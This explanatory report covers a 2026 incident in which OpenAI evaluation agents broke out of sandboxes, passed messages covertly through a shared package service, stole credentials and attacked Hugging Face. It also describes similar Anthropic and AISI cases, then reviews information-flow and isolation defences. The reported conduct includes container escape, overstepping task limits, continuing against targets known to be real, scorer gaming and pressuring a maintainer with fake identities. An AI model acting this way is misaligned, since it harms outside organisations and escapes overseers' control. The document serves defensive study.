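The shared login gave many separate agents the same access to the same storage. It also gave them a starting point for vertical escalation, because the June attack turned this ordinary login into an administrator's. Since the agents shared the login, it does not show on its own which of them wrote a particular note.

If each run had held its own short-lived credential, like the chemistry group's tokens, responders could have traced the notes and cut off one run without disturbing the others. Separate credentials alone would not have prevented the July message board. OpenAI had already removed the shared login from new work by then, and the agents still communicated.

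### A service that was both a mailbox and an exit

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet, but Artifactory had to contact outside sites to fetch packages. The agents exploited flaws to make it send requests on their behalf. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because the agents could use its internet access to get around the network rule that applied to them.

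The agents could also store data in Artifactory where other agents would find it, so the same service let them share a discovery and act on it outside the environment. Making Artifactory read-only might not have separated the agents, because it kept a shared record of the packages they had requested. Some agents first realised that others were running when they saw those requests. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and is redesigning its network controls.

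### Goals that spread from agent to agent

All four kinds of cross-agent contamination occurred on the message board.

| What spread | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A coordinating agent assigned work to agents with different tasks |
| False data | One agent told its successor that the scorer would reject strings obtained by cheating |
| Goals | Agents left their own projects to help break into Hugging Face |
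| Credentials | An agent posted the 14 Hugging Face credentials for everyone to use |

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 had followed a direct assignment or a division of labour. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

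Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. In one case, an agent agreed to an experiment that would probably leave it unable to finish its task, after another agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised the habit to unapproved channels. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

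Agents sometimes restrained one another too. When one asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. But such cases were rare, and ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none tried. One noted that it had no user to notify. Developers could give agents a way to report problems, but a laboratory shouldn't count on agents using it.

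### Tasks that no model had solved

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break into 30–40% of the target programs, so many agents had no honest way to succeed. Some of the other tasks may simply be hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they could work on a task. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has time to try everything else its environment allows.

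Training had rewarded this kind of search. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface did not allow this. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty exercises but says it cannot catch every one at the scale of its training.

The spreadsheet and protein tasks in May suggest that the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. Missing files and broken links are common in research, and the chemistry group's analysis agent could easily receive a proposal that refers to a dataset nobody uploaded. The group should accept "this cannot be done with my access" as a valid result and check that a task is possible before giving an agent days to work on it.

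### Why the June 27 alert did not stop the run

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble four times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both |
| June 27 | An ExploitGym run was scanning the internal network and using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
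| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| July 19 | Accounts linked to Artifactory were behaving unusually | Responders began stopping the runs after about five and a half hours |

The June 27 alert worked as intended. It came a day after agents gained administrator access. Responders correctly identified the evaluation and the message board, but the decision that followed was wrong.

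OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, but its report suggests some likely ones. Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, so a network scan during the test may have looked normal. The cooperation between separate agents was stranger, but it did not clearly count as either a safety or a security incident under the company's categories. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour requires escalation and who can decide to pause a run, which suggests that neither was clear in June.

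On July 5 and 6, more than a week after responders had identified the message board, incident response leaders still did not know about it or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired the service. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Stopping the run on June 27 would have cut short eight days of administrator access. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because the July agents used a different flaw in a rebuilt service. Before starting more agents, OpenAI would also have had to ask why the existing ones were cooperating.

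Delay also caused harm on July 19. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. Because agents can do this much damage within hours, responders need permission to stop an agent before investigating.

### What the breach shows about deployed agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the usual system prompts (standing instructions to stay within bounds) and without Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in Codex. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident therefore does not show how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

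OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing protections matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

These results are encouraging, but they come only from OpenAI, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover safeguards. OpenAI also ran the tests after it knew what the attack looked like. Auto-review normally checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it might not have checked notes that agents left in a service they were allowed to use. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied equally to all 700 attackers, would leave about seven, and a single agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials.

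GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is also a reason for caution. It accounted for only a small share of the attack, but it is a released model with ordinary safety training. When it ran without the other protections, some of its agents used stolen credentials and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A laboratory that runs a commercial model in its own harness may have removed some of those protections without realising it.

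The isolation failure matters regardless of which model is running. OpenAI assumed that agents in separate sandboxes were isolated from each other, but they shared a service that all of them could influence. An outside attacker who had hijacked one agent could have used the same service.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Two other organisations soon found that their own agents had attacked real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a company review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its case during an evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*.

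| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke through the network controls | A configuration mistake left access open | AISI had allowed access |
| Extent | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Cooperation between separate agents | Extensive | None reported | Some |
| Who detected the attack first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | AISI's security team |
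| Misuse classifiers | Off | Off | Off |

The percentages are not comparable, because the organisations used different tasks and looked for different things.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude was wrongly told in the prompt that it had no internet access. It therefore mistook real companies for part of the exercise and broke into the systems of three organisations. Of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

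Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were doing what they had been told in what they thought was a simulation. This explanation fits most of the behaviour but not Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also warns that three isolated cases cannot show that newer models behave better.

At AISI, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some tasks wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. This is only part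 of the explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, far faster than OpenAI had. But the alert came three days after the activity started, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

AISI's agents also worked together without a shared service inside the laboratory. One of them left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. Removing internal message boards will therefore not stop agents from working together if they can all write to the same public website.

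## Tracking where data came from

A permission check can confirm that 95 °C is an allowed heater setting without showing whether the number came from a chemist or a stranger's paper. Information flow control tracks the source by attaching labels to data, carrying them along as agents process the data, and checking them before any sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents rely on, links the method to work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

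### Labels and how they combine

Each value carries a provenance label with two parts. The trust part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The secrecy part lists who may read the value. A result inherits the most restrictive labels of its inputs, so if software computes z from x and y,

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A result based on trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. For secrecy, the join contains only the readers who appear on both labels' lists. If the chemistry group and company A may read one dataset, and the chemistry group and company B may read another, only the chemistry group may read a result based on both.

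Before a tool call runs, an enforcement point compares its labels with what the tool accepts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as

ℓ ⊑ π, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Here ℓ is the label of everything the agent had read when it chose the call, ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, and π and πᵢ are the most restrictive labels the tool accepts. The decision and the arguments have separate labels because an agent can make a call that the user wanted with a value that a stranger supplied. Two policies cover most cases: an action with consequences requires a trusted decision, and data may leave only if every recipient may read it.

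Older tracking software follows a value from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this fails with language models, which may paraphrase untrusted text, summarise it or choose their next action based on it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped the output. A cautious system therefore gives the output the join of all the labels in the prompt.

### From a downloaded paper to a heater

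Suppose the chemistry group's instrument agent can heat a flask with the set_heater tool, which requires a trusted decision and a trusted target. The literature agent downloads a paper that recommends 95 °C.

| Value | Made from | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemist's request | – | Trusted | Group |
| 2. Downloaded paper | – | Untrusted | Everyone |
| 3. Literature agent's note: "works best at 95 °C" | 1, 2 | Untrusted | Group |
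| 4. Earlier measurements | – | Trusted | Group |
| 5. Analysis agent's proposal: target 95 °C | 1, 3, 4 | Untrusted | Group |
| 6. Instrument agent's call: set_heater(95) | 5 | Untrusted | Group |

The enforcement point refuses the call or asks a chemist. By this stage two agents have reworded the recommendation, and the number 95 alone doesn't show that it came from the paper. The outcome is the same whether the paper's author lied, hid an instruction for AI systems or gave honest advice.

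Secrecy labels also stop the leak that SEAgent's flow graph missed, in which unpublished measurements end up in a web search. Only the group may read a query based on those measurements, so the query can't be sent to the search engine, which is outside the group.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For a literature search, the program might look like this:

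```
paper = download("dye catalysts")
dose  = extract(paper, "catalyst concentration")
save_note(dose)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, and a separate model without tools extracts the concentration from the paper. The planner never sees either and refers to them only as "paper" and "dose". Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. According to Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the interpreter also records which earlier values each new value depends on and checks policies when the program calls a tool.

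A sentence hidden in the paper cannot add a fourth line to this program, but it can change the value of "dose", much as an attacker changed the daughter's ID in the smart-lock attack on CaMeL. The label marks that value as untrusted, but this helps only if a later tool has a policy that requires a trusted one. The use of Python is another weakness, because features such as variables that can change type make it hard to analyse a plan before it runs (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

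In Li and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, CaMeL's perfect record against attacks came at a cost of about 23 percentage points in ordinary tasks completed.

CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. If each agent has its own copy of CaMeL, one agent can put text from a paper into its instructions to another, and the second agent's planner will treat those instructions as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents a version with one channel for instructions and another for values from tools, which keep their labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The literature agent could then send "fit the model to the attached yields" but could not quote the paper in that instruction.

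### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) first describes a simple version that gives the whole conversation one label and raises it with each new result. In that version, one untrusted email blocks every later action that has consequences.

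To avoid this, FIDES takes any part of a tool's result that would raise the conversation's label, stores it in a variable, and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about its contents. The planner can also read the contents itself, but the conversation then takes on their label, and FIDES may refuse later tool calls.

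The planner can restrict the separate model to a narrow answer, such as yes or no. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" where it would refuse untrusted text. In the researchers' example, a user wants an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the calendar event. The planner reads only a yes or no on whether there is a request. If there is one, the separate model puts the details in a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

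Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because FIDES's planner could still read the hidden text and act on it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The checks therefore provide the protection, while hiding data lets the agent do some work that the checks would otherwise block.

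| Ordinary tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3%, but that figure is for a stronger model, o1, with the checks switched off, so it does not measure how much the checks reduce performance. Some of the loss in the table came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Other failures were intended, such as banking tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

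### Prompt Flow Integrity: two agents with different access

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits an agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has the user's full access but receives a reference such as #DATA1 in place of any untrusted text. The untrusted agent reads the text but has little or no access to tools and starts with an empty memory each time. The trusted agent sends it a question and a format for the answer, then receives the answer as another reference.

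The system checks two kinds of traffic between them. It alerts the user if the trusted agent puts a reference into an action that the untrusted agent could not have taken itself, such as sending an email. It also alerts the user if the trusted agent tries to read untrusted text as instructions. For example, an agent told to find and follow a program's installation guide needs the user's consent before acting on it. A research agent would need the same consent to follow a published protocol. Each alert shows the text, its source and its intended use, and the user can choose to trust the source once, always or never.

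The Prompt Flow Integrity paper extended AgentDojo with attacks that use false data, such as phishing links, instead of instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 81.4% of tasks against an ordinary agent and in none against an agent using Prompt Flow Integrity. Using it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 61.9%, and from 89.5% to 68.4% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. About three quarters of the extra failures happened because the model misused references or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions, so the drop may be smaller with newer models.

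The researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, so the 0% figure holds only if users never approve a harmful request. Users would have received about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 if they had to approve every tool call. The researchers report no false positives, but they counted an alert as correct whenever a privileged action used untrusted data, even if that use was harmless.

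### When the next step depends on the source

Across these tests, the three designs cost between 16 and 46 percentage points of ordinary work. How much a research group would lose depends on what it asks its agents to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turn out to be:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Here D is the set of possible contents of the data, and S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the contents are d. "Summarise these three papers and send the summary to a chemist" is data independent, but "Read these papers and test the most promising catalyst" is not, because the right experiment depends on what the papers say.

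Labels work very well for data-independent tasks. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, on the WASP benchmark, where agents only have to post a comment or upvote a post. No attack succeeded, and Prudentia never needed human help. On AgentDojo, which includes both data-independent and data-dependent tasks, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, partly because its planner has access to the labels and policies and can look for a plan that complies with them.

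Much of research is harder to secure because the next step depends on what the agent reads. A CaMeL planner cannot revise its plan when a paper describes a better measurement method. A FIDES planner can read the paper but may then lose permission to start an experiment. Prompt Flow Integrity would ask a chemist whether to go ahead.

Searching the literature is easier to automate safely. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that must find related work and compare it with a private project. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install a comparison program, which would send the project's design document to an attacker. Flowsh, the shell that monitors what commands do, lets the agent search, download and extract text without interruption. It prompts the user only about installing and running the program.

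### How everything becomes untrusted

Under the join rule, labels can only become more restrictive. If each input to an agent independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance that its context is still trusted after 20 inputs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

In a laboratory that feeds results back into its next experiment, one untrusted input can make every later proposal untrusted within a single cycle. FIDES labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read, so the result is untrusted if any of these is. Suppose a chemist approves a run based on an untrusted downloaded paper. The new measurement is then untrusted, even though the group's own instrument produced it. When the analysis agent fits its model to that measurement, the model and every proposal that follows become untrusted too.

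In Flowsh, files that a command has changed keep the restrictive label even after the user approves the changes. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so they survive restarts, whereas SEAgent loses the record that yesterday's notes came from the web. But storing labels this way also makes their accumulation permanent.

Flowsh's tests show how much work this can block. With no one available to approve requests, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Secrecy made most of the difference:

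| Data in the task | Completed without approvals | Completed with a perfect approver |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted, some of it private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Researchers constantly compare outside papers with their own unpublished results, so much of their work belongs in the second row. Tasks in that row needed about 2.5 approvals per completed task.

Coarse labels speed up the accumulation. Flowsh counts a file as read as soon as a command opens it, and it gives everything from one website the same label, so a carefully maintained dataset on GitHub is no more trusted than a stranger's comment there. A cruder system in the same test marked all output from the shell and file tools as untrusted and private. Without approvals, it completed 35.3% of office-style tasks, while Flowsh completed 58.8%. More precise tracking would block less work, but a paper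 that actually influenced an experiment would still make the result untrusted.

### Endorsement by a person

Endorsement means that a person relabels untrusted data as trusted, which can replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for an agent. The agent asks the user once to endorse the email instead of asking ten times to approve each action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and it completed almost as many tasks as FIDES.

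An endorsement covers everything in the text, including parts the person did not read. If a chemist endorses a whole paper because its table of concentrations looks right, an instruction hidden in the appendix becomes trusted too. It is safer to endorse only the extracted numbers, with their source shown beside them. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would always stop an attack, but the experiments on approval fatigue contradict this. They deliberately left out the equivalent of endorsement for secrecy, a blanket permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

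### Narrow data types

A narrow data type limits how much information an untrusted source can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A whole-number heater target between 4 and 150 °C carries at most about 7.2 bits, which is too little for a written instruction, but a wrong value could still overheat a flask.

Even a one-bit answer can cause harm. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a "yes" could send confidential data out of the organisation. They recommend checking whether the source has the authority to make that decision. For example, a workflow may take a concentration from a paper but should not rely on the paper for approval to start a run. A series of small answers can also carry a lot of information, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish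 more than a million cases.

Costa and colleagues left narrow types out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results do not show how much lost work these types would recover.

### Independent replication

Scientists normally trust a surprising result only after repeating it, but the join rule does not allow this. Ten untrusted papers that agree are still untrusted, because U ⊔ U = U. The chemistry group would need an explicit rule, such as trusting a published yield once its own instrument has reproduced it to within 5%.

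Replication has to be independent. If two sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are unrelated, but 10% when both copied the same possibly poisoned dataset.

The group also has to act on an untrusted suggestion to test it. It could use untrusted values to set wells and concentrations within an approved campaign, where the worst outcome is a few wasted samples, and still require trusted values for the heater. More detailed labels would also help. Costa and colleagues note that a trust label can list everyone who might have influenced a value, and the join then combines the lists. From a label reading "paper's author, our chromatograph", the group could see that an outsider suggested the experiment and that its own instrument was involved in the result, which it couldn't learn from a plain "untrusted" label.

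### What labels cannot catch

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the group's chromatograph drifts out of calibration, its false readings still carry a trusted label and pass every check of that label. Only calibration and control samples would reveal the error.

Hostile text can also corrupt an answer without changing any action. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the summarising model return an empty summary. Text in a paper could similarly make the model leave out the paper's failed experiments, and the literature agent would save a misleading note without breaking a rule.

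Secrets can leak through an agent's choice of actions. FIDES guarantees only that protected data do not flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read them. If the analysis agent orders more cobalt salt only when a secret catalyst works, the supplier can infer the result from the order. The timing and size of network messages can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would in effect forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible once it might have read a secret.

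Like SEAgent's rules, labels are a weak defence against an agent that misbehaves without outside influence. FIDES and CaMeL both trust the planner, so they treat any decision that no outside text influenced as trusted, however bad it is. The first forbidden actions in the 2026 breach could have passed for this reason. Under the policy in Flowsh's tests, an agent in a trusted context may send private data to any website. An operator can remove that exception, but this requires more approvals.

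Finally, data can travel through a channel that the tracker does not monitor. Flowsh blocks most such channels by limiting each command to files and to network traffic that it monitors. It treats even a request to read a web page as sending data, because the server can store what the request contains. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

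Data loses its original label when it passes through an outside service, because Flowsh gives everything it receives from a service that service's default label. In its tests, the default for package repositories was trusted and public. The agents in the OpenAI breach left their notes in a service of this kind, so a tracker with the same setting would have labeled those notes as trusted when other agents retrieved them. A laboratory should reserve the trusted label for services that its agents cannot write to.

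## Isolating agents from each other and from the network

Provenance labels cannot be used to track data that travels through an unmonitored channel, so a laboratory also has to control which channels exist. Two agents are isolated if no unapproved path connects them, directly or through a third service.

A graph makes this definition exact. It has a point for every agent, service and file store, and an arrow from x to y if something x does can change something y reads. A point is a gate if people have approved an exchange there and software checks what passes. Agents A and B are isolated if every path along the arrows from A to B or from B to A passes through a gate.

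### How one cache connects two sandboxes

Suppose each agent in the chemistry group runs in its own sandbox with its own files. The literature agent sends notes to the analysis agent through one gate, the analysis agent sends proposals to the instrument agent through another, and measurements return through a third. The agents are isolated because, ignoring the internet, removing the gates splits the graph into three unconnected parts.

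The group then adds a cache of software packages that both the literature agent and the analysis agent can write to. This adds the path literature agent → cache → analysis agent to the graph, and its reverse. The two agents are no longer isolated from each other, even though both sandboxes still work perfectly.

Blocking uploads may not stop agents from communicating through a package service. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, its agents wrote messages in folder names instead of in files, according to OpenAI's technical report. Responders eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate.

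About 1,200 agents used that message board, which makes 719,400 pairs. Testing every pair for a direct connection between sandboxes might have found none. Listing the shared services and recording who can read or write to each one is quicker and more reliable than testing pairs. Even this list misses some channels, since programs on the same processor can signal by slowing each other down, so complete isolation would require separate machines.

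### What each layer stops

| Layer | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | A program opening forbidden files or making forbidden system requests | A flaw in the operating system's kernel |
| Container | A program seeing other containers' files and processes | A flaw in the kernel, which all the containers share |
| Virtual machine | A program reaching the host's kernel, because each machine has its own | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines |
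| Separate credentials | One agent using another's access | Messages through a service that both may use |
| Separate storage | Files passing between agents, or from one run to the next | Messages over the network |
| Egress control | Traffic leaving for unapproved destinations | An approved service that forwards traffic |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by whether programs share the host's kernel, run inside a programming language's own protected environment, or have a separate kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. On July 19, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine.

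*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model with shell access inside a container can break out through configuration mistakes, excessive privileges, kernel flaws or weaknesses in the container software. The container runs inside a second sandbox to keep the test safe. Claude Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark. Each task contains a weakness to find, so this result does not mean that a model can escape from every container, but a laboratory should no longer rely on a container alone to hold a capable agent.

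*Tracekit Box* gives every job its own small virtual machine. It also addresses weaknesses in the usual egress control, a list of permitted domain names: looking up a name can itself carry data out, a permitted name can point to an internal machine, and the address behind a name can change between the check and the connection. To protect passwords, it keeps only a placeholder in the virtual machine, and a proxy outside adds the real password to requests for the exact sites that need it. An agent that takes over its whole virtual machine therefore finds no working password there.

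A layer doesn't protect against an agent that can change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined the agent programs OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. All four also put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context, which none of the layers in the table prevents.

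### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for assistants that run apps from suppliers who do not trust each other. Each app gets a "spoke" with its own model and memory, so text that one app reads does not enter another app's prompt. A central "hub" receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes on only the data that app needs.

Spokes can communicate only through the hub. If the chemistry group used this design, a request from the analysis agent to the literature agent would go through these steps:

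1. The analysis agent's spoke asks the hub for a function, such as finding a published yield.
2. The hub returns the required formats for the request and the answer.
3. The spoke sends a request in that format, and the hub passes it to the literature agent's spoke.
4. The literature agent's spoke sends its answer back through the hub.

Ordinary software handles the messages at both ends and drops any with the wrong format, so an injected instruction cannot override this check. The user must approve the function, the request and the answer, but can give lasting permission. The hub also warns the user about requests that do not fit the plan it made at the start.

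Dates and whole numbers are easy to check automatically, but if a format allows free text, a person has to screen the message, which brings back the problem of tired reviewers. The design also tries only to keep hostile text from spreading to other apps, not to stop it from taking over the app that reads it.

Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the test queries. Wu and colleagues found no loss of functionality, but in Ji and colleagues' later tests IsolateGPT made far fewer correct tool calls than an undefended agent. The two teams used different tasks, so any loss of functionality probably depends on how often apps need to work together. IsolateGPT runs its spokes as separate processes on one computer. Research agents that run their own code would need stronger isolation for each spoke.

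### Two research systems from 2026

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. It runs the code for each experiment in a container that has network access only while it installs software and downloads data. The system cuts off access before the experiment starts, so the code can't send out results or download ready-made answers. The code reports its measurements through a read-only module, which prevents it from rewriting how the system scores it.

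The firewall rules that cut off the network are inside the container. The experiment does not run as an administrator, but code that gained administrator rights in the container could remove the rules. Those rights would not be enough to remove rules set on the host.

The containers also don't fully separate the experiments, because AutoResearchClaw saves lessons from each run and adds them to the prompts of later ones. In an audit of 20 papers, Liu and colleagues found text about "learned skills" in the body of nine, which suggests that stored material leaks into the results.

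*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that look for better solutions to problems a program can check, such as finding smaller circuits. Each agent works in a new sandbox with the network off by default. The scoring code, hidden test data and credentials never enter that sandbox, and a controlling program scores each solution in a separate one. When the system also chooses its own problems, only the agents that select a problem and audit its scoring program have network access. No agent can publish, so Ganesan personally posted every public result.

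The controlling program checks an agent's spending before every model call and ends the run once the spending reaches a limit, $4 by default. Ganesan added this limit after one agent spent $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88.

| | AutoResearchClaw | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network | On for installation and data, off for the experiment | Off by default, on for choosing and auditing problems |
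| Scoring code | Readable but not writable | Outside the sandbox |
| Resource limits | Memory and running time | Spending per run and per session |
| What later runs receive | Lessons from earlier runs | Earlier solutions and public scores |
| Publishing | Exports a finished paper | Left to a person |

Isolating the scoring code protects it from tampering, but agents can still exploit weak scoring rules. Infinity Machine's agents did so four times, even though the scoring code was out of their reach. In one case, an agent that had to build the smallest possible model made it appear smaller by rewriting some of its parameters as constants, which the scorer did not count.

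Isolation also failed by accident in Infinity Machine when two jobs that started in the same second received the same session folder. Ganesan cancelled both jobs and added random text to future folder names.

Ganesan saw no attempts to escape or read hidden data but did not search the agents' records systematically. Liu and colleagues' experiments measured the quality of the research, not the strength of the sandbox. Both designs are sensible, but there is little evidence of how well they would contain an agent that tried to escape.

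### IBM's penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product diagnosed and fixed software bugs, and the other let customers build their own agents. In both tests, the researchers were able to execute their own commands inside the products' containers and found that the containers did little to confine them.

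| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Containers could reach internal resources, in one case copies of other code projects | Run agents under accounts with few permissions, and have the kernel restrict files and system requests |
| Containers could connect to outside computers | Allow connections only to listed destinations |
| One product's container held leftover certificates and details of internal systems | Build minimal containers and remove sensitive material |
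| The same product kept files from one session to the next | Clean the environment so that no data carries over |

The last finding is the cache problem spread over time, because a later user could read what an earlier one left behind.

The developers had relied partly on existing cloud security, which included monitoring for unusual behaviour, but it did not flag the testers' activity because the commands came from trusted internal services. The first team also assumed that a user who tagged a bug for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did.

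Tests of two products cannot establish how common these faults are, and the testers had access to the first product's code. But these were basic faults in commercial systems that had gone through security review. A university group that assembles its own system should expect some of them. Eykholt and colleagues argue that developers need ready-made, hardened sandboxes because most are not security experts.

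### OpenAI's redesign

Much of what OpenAI changed was a response to the events of July 9, when two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls blocked it as intended, but the agent got around them through Artifactory, the shared package service.

On July 20, OpenAI required all workloads in this environment to run in small virtual machines and, at first, blocked all their outbound traffic. Its longer-term design has three parts:

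- **Execution:** high-risk or untrusted code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- **Network:** one set of controls operates at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a cached service for specific workflows.
- **Supporting services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that these workloads can still reach.

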